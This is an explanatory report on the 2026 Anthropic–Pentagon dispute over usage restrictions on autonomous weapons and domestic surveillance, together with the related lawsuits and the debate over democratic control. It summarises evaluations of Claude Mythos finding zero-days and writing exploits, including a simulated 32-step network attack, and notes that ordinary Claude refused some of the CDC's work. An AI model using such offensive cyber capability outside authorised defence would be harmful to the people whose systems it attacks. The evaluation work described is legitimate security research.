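# AI companies that hold national-security capabilities governments want

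## What governments want from AI companies and how they get it

A few private companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and cyber defenders want to use them, but in most cases their governments neither built nor own them. The companies can refuse to sell, or sell with conditions. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to court after a dispute over two such conditions.

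In bargaining theory, leverage is the power to obtain terms from the other side because refusing would leave that side worse off than accepting. It depends largely on each party's outside option, which is the best result that party can get if the two sides never agree. A supplier has little leverage over an agency that can buy a nearly equal model from a rival next week, but a lot if nobody else sells anything close. The terms suppliers seek are usually usage restrictions, which forbid certain uses of their models, such as the mass surveillance of a country's own citizens.

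### What agencies do with the models

Much of the public detail on military use comes from the lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) had looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 it could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect certain kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations (attacks on other people's computer systems). Language models are attractive for analysis and planning because they can read far more reports than a staff officer can, summarise them, and draft options for a commander to compare.

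On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though the companies may have received much less. The money was for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with software tools and little human direction. CDAO wanted them for warfighting, intelligence and administration. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years. Signing with four firms at once gave the Pentagon alternatives to each of them from the start, at least where their models are close substitutes.

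### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

For a short time in spring 2026, one supplier seemed to have no close substitute in finding software flaws.

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an attacker crash a machine or take control of it. Specialists call a flaw a zero-day when those who could fix it don't know about it. To use one, an attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into access or damage. Finding flaws takes the same skill whether a defender wants to repair them or an intelligence agency wants to use them to enter a foreign network. An AI model with this skill has a security-relevant capability, meaning one that matters to defence, intelligence or cyber security.

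On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-days, or previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

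*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff tested the model. They put a program in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. Outside experts reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

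Mythos Preview improved most on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, in writing exploits. In an experiment using Firefox flaws that had since been patched, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 in a rerun. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this; Carlini and colleagues explain that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. A company trying to build a better coding model can therefore develop a capability of great interest to a spy agency without any government asking for it.

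The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeds 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is good evidence about small, weakly defended systems but little evidence about well-defended ones.

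Epoch AI, a research group that gathered about fifteen public cyber benchmarks, also judged the model a major advance in developing exploits. But its lead over competitors was small. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it finished the 32-step attack in six attempts out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which would end whatever leverage Mythos gave it.

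Anthropic chose not to put Mythos Preview on general sale. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's skill at exploits as one of the main reasons. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in software they depend on. It named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

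In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, many of them in power, water, health care and communications, from more than 15 countries. Anthropic admitted organisations based on how much harm a successful attack on their code would do, and estimated that for most partners such an attack would affect over 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, had also received access.

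Anthropic, a private company, chose which organisations could use the best available tool to defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI was vetting applicants for a less restricted version of its own model in a similar way.

The US government also played a growing part in decisions about access. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before the launch, later gave government partners access, and consulted Washington about the June expansion. In late April the White House had objected to a plan to widen access from about 50 organisations to 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials were concerned about misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve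 so many customers without slowing down the government's own use, which included work at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". If the reports of the objection are right, officials saw private companies as competitors for a scarce supply. In June the administration went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the successor model, Mythos 5, then approved access for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

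Since October the arrangement has looked more like licensing. Under Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security teams apply for one of three levels of access. On 30 November the current model, Mythos 5.2, first became available in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for sensitive US government work. Public-sector teams that want to use it there still apply to Anthropic, according to the company's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026).

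The benefit to defenders is harder to measure than the number of flaws. Some organisations with early access reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the work had not reduced cyber risk enough. It had said in June that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing the flaws that the models find.

### How a model reaches a government

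An agency that wants a model for secret work has more to arrange than a Glasswing partner did.

The simplest way for an agency to use an AI model is the way a business does, by sending requests over a network to a model running in a cloud provider's data centre. For sensitive material, the government must first authorise the service. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, cleared Claude at the highest levels for unclassified and "controlled unclassified" information (material that is not secret but that the government still protects).

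Commercial models may not suit government users, so companies make adapted versions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, ran into refusals when it used the ordinary version of Claude in 2025, and Anthropic then worked with the government to resolve them. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. Ordinary Claude has safeguards that can detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

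Next, the model has to be installed where officials work, often through a contractor. Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract, and officials then use it through software they already have. In its July 2025 announcement, CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, listed several such routes, including an Army workspace that runs on a product called Ask Sage and two Pentagon data platforms, Advana and the Maven Smart System.

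A supplier needs a security clearance to work on classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon's vetting body, examined Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon and the cloud providers then test every new model before it is used in operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with what people would answer. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

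By the end of this process, the supplier has given up most of its practical control. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter an installed model or shut one down, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. A usage restriction on such a system is a contractual promise that the supplier has no technical means of enforcing.

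A supplier that installs a model on an agency's systems still controls access to the next model. Nobody can update an installed Claude; Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one entirely. An agency that stops dealing with the company could in principle keep running the model it has, but it would fall behind, and the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview suggests how fast that can happen. A supplier has somewhat more control when it provides the model through the cloud, since it also decides whose application to approve.

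### Private money and a civilian market

Private firms have long made weapons for governments, and contractors make many US military systems (Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). AI differs in that commercial firms pay for most of the research and aim it at civilian uses. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, contrasts AI with military technologies that grew out of national-security needs and federal funding.

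A government that orders a fighter aircraft writes the specification and pays for the development, so it can settle most questions about use before the aircraft exists. With a language model, the government is one customer among many, and it arrives after the maker has written terms of use. Patell and Guest observe that companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, and they think the US government might buy highly strategic capabilities from firms that remain independent of it.

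That independence doesn't necessarily make the firms reluctant to sell. Bowne, a US military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite contracting rules that suited them poorly. But the research predates March 2023, and no company then had anything like Mythos to withhold.

People disagree about who should set the limits once a government buys AI. In the American dispute, both sides appeal to democracy. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases. Both arguments concern democratic oversight, which is the ability of voters,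 legislatures, courts and independent inspectors to know of, limit and correct the use of power by a government or a company. A supplier's refusal might protect that ability against the state, or it might itself be a use of power that voters cannot correct. Others want the legislature, rather than either man, to write the limits into law.

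## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The lawsuits made months of private negotiation public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 and set out the undisputed facts in its ruling. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides agree on most of the dates and documents, but disagree about what Anthropic's people said in two conversations and why the government reacted so strongly.

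### The talks over GenAI.mil

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform through which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to remove all its usage restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to replace them with an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the government, contractors and subcontractors use Claude for anything the law allows.

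According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Pentagon later extended this demand from the new platform to every existing and future use of Claude. If so, Anthropic, which could previously have turned down GenAI.mil and kept its existing work, now risked losing both.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. It kept two that had been in its terms for the Pentagon from the beginning, which banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

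Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, so a more reliable model might remove it. A language model picks its answer from a range of probable ones, so it can respond differently to the same prompt, and it sometimes confidently gives false information. Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude to conduct lethal warfare without human oversight, and it thought the model could not yet do so responsibly.

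A better model would make the surveillance problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's worry that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social associations, each harmless alone, into a comprehensive portrait of any American. Anthropic argued that Congress had written the surveillance laws before anyone could do this on a large scale, so a promise to obey the law would offer little protection. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

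In a January email, Amodei told the Pentagon that these proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing how it ran operations. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The Pentagon could have addressed doubts about reliability with more testing, but not an objection of principle, and its officials came to describe Amodei as ideological.

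### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position general policy. The six-page AI strategy he signed (Department of War, 2026) is mostly about speed. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, and he wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend. He also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave acquisition officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

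The memorandum did not mention Anthropic, but it left Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering who led the talks, with very little he could concede. To accept either of Anthropic's restrictions, he would have had to make an exception to the secretary's order.

Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the restrictions "just not workable" and offering Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei replied that US law does permit domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". In a 15 February email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he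 suggested some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language.

Both sides also spoke publicly. Amodei published an essay in January that called for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In mid-February an unnamed Pentagon source told reporters that cutting ties with Anthropic would be painful and that the Pentagon would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand".

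### The missile question

In one of the disputed conversations, Michael asked Amodei whether the rule on autonomous weapons would prevent Claude from helping to stop missiles if they were heading for the United States.

Albergotti (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the exchange in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during a hypothetical missile attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every draft it had proposed would have allowed missile defence. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a defence official summed up Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out". The official placed the exchange in January, but Albergotti places it in early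 December.

Michael later made a similar but more general claim in a court declaration. He stated that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. This was his basis for writing, in a memorandum of 2 March, that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

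The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage restrictions. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the Pentagon had never raised that accusation during the talks, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic court filing reveals Pentagon said both sides were “very close”* (2026).

Whether "approval role" is a fair description depends on the kind of exception Anthropic offered for missile defence. The phrase would be harsh but understandable if the Pentagon had to call the company for permission during an attack, but no call would have been necessary if the contract itself exempted missile defence. Anthropic's denial rests on written drafts, which are easier to check than anyone's memory of a meeting. Amodei also repeated on 24 February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

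A written exemption for missiles would probably not have been enough by then. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", a Pentagon official told Albergotti. On this view, any list of forbidden uses is a problem because commanders cannot predict which exemptions they will need.

### Claude and the raid in Venezuela

The other disputed conversation followed the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The military used Claude in the operation through Palantir, a software contractor, people familiar with the matter told Albergotti. An Anthropic employee later asked Palantir about Claude's role. A senior Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

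In his March memorandum, Michael described an incident of this kind as a serious breach of trust. He wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned, during active military operations, a use of Claude that its contract clearly permitted. In a later declaration, he attributed the questioning to an unnamed Anthropic executive speaking to a software vendor.

The court, which refers to the matter only as the "Operation Incident", could not tell from the government's record whether the executive had questioned the operation's legality, its morality, or Claude's ability to do the task. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the break, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

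The evidence that Anthropic tried to interfere is weak. The Pentagon's alarm is easier to understand if its officials had just noticed how much they relied on one supplier, because a supplier's question sounds more threatening to a customer who has no replacement ready. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reports Michael's account of defence leaders realising that Anthropic was indispensable and that they might lose access.

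### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on 24 February. The government does not dispute Heck's account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure.

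He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, and it excludes the supplier from certain procurement. He also threatened to bar Anthropic from working with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

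The threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to supply its product contradict each other as judgments about the company. A government that believes a supplier might sabotage its systems has no reason to force that supplier to provide more of the same product. The threats fit together well enough as bargaining tactics, since exclusion would punish Anthropic for refusing and compulsion would make refusing useless. An unnamed official quoted in Anthropic's complaint said of the company that "we need them and we need them now", but Hegseth's remark about other vendors implied the opposite.

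Amodei refused on 26 February. He said in a public statement that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation but could not "in good conscience" agree to the terms. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier without disrupting its operations, as he had in earlier emails.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the same day that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and only wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Michael accused Amodei on X of having a "God-complex" and wanting to personally control the US military.

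Amodei disagreed with Parnell's account, which implied that the two sides were fighting over uses neither of them planned. In a leaked memo to staff, he wrote that the Pentagon had offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's current terms if the company deleted one phrase, about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The phrase matched the surveillance that worried Anthropic most, and he found the request "very suspicious". techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal* (2026) reproduces the passage, which suggests that surveillance, not weapons, was the last obstacle to a deal. But this is one negotiator's account, from an angry memo about both a rival and the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei withdrew parts of the memo with an apology. His account is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's insistence on unrestricted access for every lawful purpose.

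### The directives of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He went much further by ordering that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have forced a company that sold boots to the army to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Anthropic was nevertheless to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

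Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its government-wide AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Treasury, the State Department and others followed within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about continuing to deal with it.

Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In his memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". Officials had already said that Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed an agreement covering classified systems.

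Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Washington Post that the Pentagon's remedy was simply to cancel the contract. The most contested question in the case is why the Pentagon went further. Anthropic alleges that the government was punishing the company for its public views on AI safety. The government says it lost trust in a supplier that would not accept its terms.

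The directives support Anthropic to some extent. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth complained of "corporate virtue-signaling". These complaints have little to do with sabotage. The two sides were also already on bad terms. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October, and Amodei had attacked the administration's policy on selling AI chips to China. Michael held stock in Anthropic's rival xAI, according to financial disclosures described by The Next Web, though this does not show that the shares influenced him.

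The government's best reply is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, including when the Pentagon gave it the July 2025 agreement, yet the government acted against it only after it refused to drop the restrictions. But Anthropic had refused privately for months before it said so publicly on 26 February, the day before the directives. The government could therefore have been responding to either the refusal or Anthropic's speech. The California court found that the speech was a substantial motive.

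### Designation and removal

Hegseth announced the designation before the Pentagon had prepared the case for it. The government's record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, the date of Michael's four-page memorandum.

Michael argued that the risk had grown during the negotiations. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role, used the talks for public relations, become hostile in the press, and questioned an operation. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, though the company cannot do either to an installed model. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

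On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he had reviewed Anthropic's latest contract draft with lawyers and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He attached what appears to be updated language and added that he was running out of time. At 8:48 that evening, Anthropic received a letter dated 3 March in which Hegseth told the company it was a supply-chain risk. He gave no reasons beyond the wording of the statute. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the determination itself on 19 March.

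Neither side disputes that Michael sent the email. The judge found it difficult to reconcile with Michael's description, two days earlier, of an "unacceptable national security threat". The government argued that the email supported its case, because officials bent on punishing Anthropic's speech would not have kept negotiating. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reports that some people at Anthropic believed they had been very close to a deal. But even wording that satisfied Michael would have needed approval from Hegseth, who had already signed his decision and still insisted on "all lawful uses".

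The designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from being a contractor or subcontractor in procurement for national security systems, but did not stop military suppliers from using Claude in unrelated business. Hegseth did not withdraw the post, so those suppliers had two conflicting statements about what they could do.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by early September. The order also applied to defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising the appeals court's opinion, dates the order to 6 March and adds that removal was to happen "as soon as practical". Axios reported later that month that the military was still using Claude, extensively in the war with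 Iran.

Amodei and Michael were talking again by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026), but they did not reach an agreement in time to prevent litigation. Anthropic sued in federal court in northern California on 9 March (Beck, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, 2026). It filed a separate petition in the appeals court in Washington the same day, because only that court could review a second letter Hegseth had sent under another statute.

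## The view that elected governments should set the terms

Several prominent commentators who think the Pentagon was right about Anthropic's contract also think it was wrong to blacklist the company. In their view, a company that sells AI to the armed forces should sell it for every lawful use or not sell it to them at all. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Decisions about the use of force belong to officials who answer to voters.
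2. A supplier that restricts how the armed forces use its product takes over part of those decisions, and nobody elected its executives.
3. The law already limits what officials may do, and elected legislators can tighten it.
4. A supplier should therefore accept the law as the only limit, or stay out of the business.

### Electoral accountability

An op-ed in The Washington Times (2026) argues that elected leaders and the civilians they appoint bear the moral and political responsibility for using force. They also answer to voters in a way that contractors do not. Hardly anyone disputes this starting premise, and Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon.

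Supporters of this view argue that a company that restricts how a government uses its technology takes over part of the government's decisions. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, for example, somebody has to decide which weapons count as autonomous. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, made this point in a post quoted by the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Luckey asked whether a contract that allows autonomy only for defence would cover protecting an asset during an attack on someone else, or an aircraft carrier stationed off a country that regards its presence as offensive. These are questions of military policy, and a supplier that can insist on its own answers is making that policy, however sensible the rule sounded in the contract.

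OpenAI said its agreement with the Pentagon kept the same two red lines as Anthropic, but according to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*, it let the Pentagon define "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appealed to the authority of a democratically elected government. Luckey's objection doesn't apply to this kind of agreement, since officials decide what the terms mean. But limits that the Pentagon defines for itself may add little to existing law.

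In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026), Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with both of Anthropic's restrictions but thinks the company should not be the one to set them. Gantt accepts that suppliers may lawfully attach conditions, and often do, but objects that these conditions settle what the military may do on behalf of almost 350 million Americans, who cannot hold the company to account. Gantt thinks good intentions make this worse, because a company that sets rules for everyone's benefit is doing Congress's job, whereas an oil company's lobbyist asks Congress for a favour that it can refuse. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) admires Anthropic's refusal but calls the situation "upside down" for a democracy, because the company could change its mind tomorrow.

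These writers all want limits on the armed forces, and they want the law to set them. According to Tech Policy Press, the Pentagon's position was that the government is responsible for obeying the law and that vendors need not build legal compliance into their code. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) recommends that the Pentagon make itself as capable as it can within the law, and that the public get the law changed if it finds a military use unacceptable.

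The Washington Times op-ed also cites the precedent of private firms that supplied radar, jet engines and GPS without any veto over how the military used them. This precedent is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the think tank CEPA points out, the Pentagon used to either build critical technologies itself or tightly control their production. Those suppliers had little chance to set conditions, so their failure to set any doesn't show that they agreed the government should set the terms.

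Luckey's position is stricter than the four steps above. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wants defence companies to go beyond the law in choosing whom they work with wants a "corporatocracy". On that reading, even the decision not to sell is partly the government's. Most others who make the argument would leave the company free to refuse to sell.

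### Strategic technology and the state

Thompson calls Luckey's argument a good one but makes another, which he calls "more basic and brutal". Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons, a company that controls it and won't defer to the government is building a power that could rival the US military. In his view, no government will tolerate that, so either the company accepts a subordinate position or the government destroys it or removes its chief executive.

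Noah Smith, an economics writer and a friend of Amodei, reaches much the same conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He starts from the state's monopoly on force. Americans can own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs, because a state that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. AI companies expect their models to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so Smith thinks the companies cannot expect to keep full control of those models. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) adds that Anthropic and its rivals spent years making the nuclear comparison themselves, which strengthened the government's claim.

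Grogan (2026) writes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that governments have acted as gatekeepers for every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that changed the balance of power between states, and he expects the same for AI. He thinks open-weight models will give governments the firmest control, because governments can download and run these models themselves and no vendor can take them away.

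These arguments give more reason to expect government control than to think it justified. Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for more public oversight of AI, objects that Thompson infers what everyone else should accept from how powerful states behave. Smith's version applies, in his words, to "a republic, a democracy, or otherwise". It would support the Chinese Communist Party's control of Chinese AI companies equally well, so it can't show that government control is democratic.

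Wiblin also doubted in March that fear of private superweapons explained the Pentagon's behaviour. A government with that fear, he argued, would act on the whole industry, not just the one company that had been warning about the danger. Thompson's prediction has looked better since then. In June the administration took control over access to Mythos 5, which is much closer to how a state treats a strategic weapon.

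### Military reliability

Emil Michael argued in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026) that commanders need to know in advance what their tools will do. He said that when he took over the AI portfolio in August 2025, he found 25 pages of terms listing things the Pentagon could not do, including using Anthropic's AI to plan missile or bomb strikes. In the negotiations, he put a series of scenarios to the company. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night, too many for people to stop, but an AI system could destroy them with a laser. Anthropic granted an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. The two sides give conflicting accounts of this case. Michael decided that negotiating exceptions one by one could not work, saying, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department".

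Luckey worries that if the Pentagon accepts one company's conditions, others will want their own, and planners will have to check every operation against several sets of rules. He called the result a "patchwork", according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026).

Both points are stronger objections to 25 pages of terms than to the two restrictions that remained at the end. Axios reported that the Pentagon was still using Claude in mid-March, during the war with Iran, without violating Anthropic's terms. Michael said the Pentagon would extend the phase-out if a sensitive operation required it. So the military could work under the terms for at least the first weeks of a war, even if it didn't want to depend on them.

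The government responds that the terms might get worse. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier that forbids two uses today could train its next model to refuse a third. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling for the Pentagon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), also mentions officials' uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as needed.

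But officials face some of this uncertainty with any language model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the government's distrust of the company. Anthropic's own objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, because a commander can't plan around a model's mistakes either. Still, Michael's wish for a "reliable, steady partner" on autonomy, which The Republic reports, is a good reason to prefer another supplier.

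### Whether a refusal is a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. A veto blocks an action, but when a company declines to sell for one purpose, the government can still buy elsewhere, build its own system or do the job without AI. Wiblin argues that people in a democracy may refuse to work on projects they oppose, while undemocratic states don't let them refuse. The Pentagon already had agreements with three of Anthropic's rivals, so if Hegseth was right that other vendors had no such concerns, Anthropic could not have blocked anything for long.

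Anthropic could have blocked some things for a while. Until shortly before the break, only its models were in use in classified settings, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Thompson quotes. Replacing them was going to take months, and a refusal works like a veto while the buyer has no substitute. It would also work like one if every capable supplier refused the same thing. Luckey had this wider danger in mind when he recalled that Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. He said that if companies could do this to the government generally, Silicon Valley executives would have more power over foreign policy than the president.

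The Department of War can reduce the danger without forcing anyone to sell. In its January strategy, it told programme managers to use modular designs so that they could replace a component at commercial speed without the main contractor's help. A single company's refusal matters less when the department can easily swap that company's model for another.

Elected governments had themselves agreed to the restrictions, which complicates this view. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser whom Smith quotes at length, thinks the military probably shouldn't accept policy limits from contractors. But he points out that the Biden administration accepted them, and so did the Trump administration until it changed its mind. A contract binds the Pentagon only because officials who answer to voters have signed it. Gantt replies that such agreements take effect quietly, and that voters would have learned less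 about the administration's approach to military AI if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms. Wiblin thinks terms that outlast the people who sign them can be useful, since a careful defence secretary might want to restrain a less scrupulous successor.

### When the law is silent or officials stretch it

"Any lawful use" is a weak limit when few laws apply. The blog Birchtree objects that Congress has passed no statute on military uses of AI and has never defined a fully autonomous weapon. On this view, the Pentagon was relying on executive power rather than on anything legislators had decided.

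Thompson also recalls from Edward Snowden's leaks that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, can be "aggressive and creative" in deciding what surveillance is legal, and he writes that one might have hoped telecom companies would take a stand like Anthropic's. This is a large concession, because if those companies ought to have refused, then an unelected executive's refusal can sometimes protect the public, and the rule that suppliers should defer to officials has exceptions.

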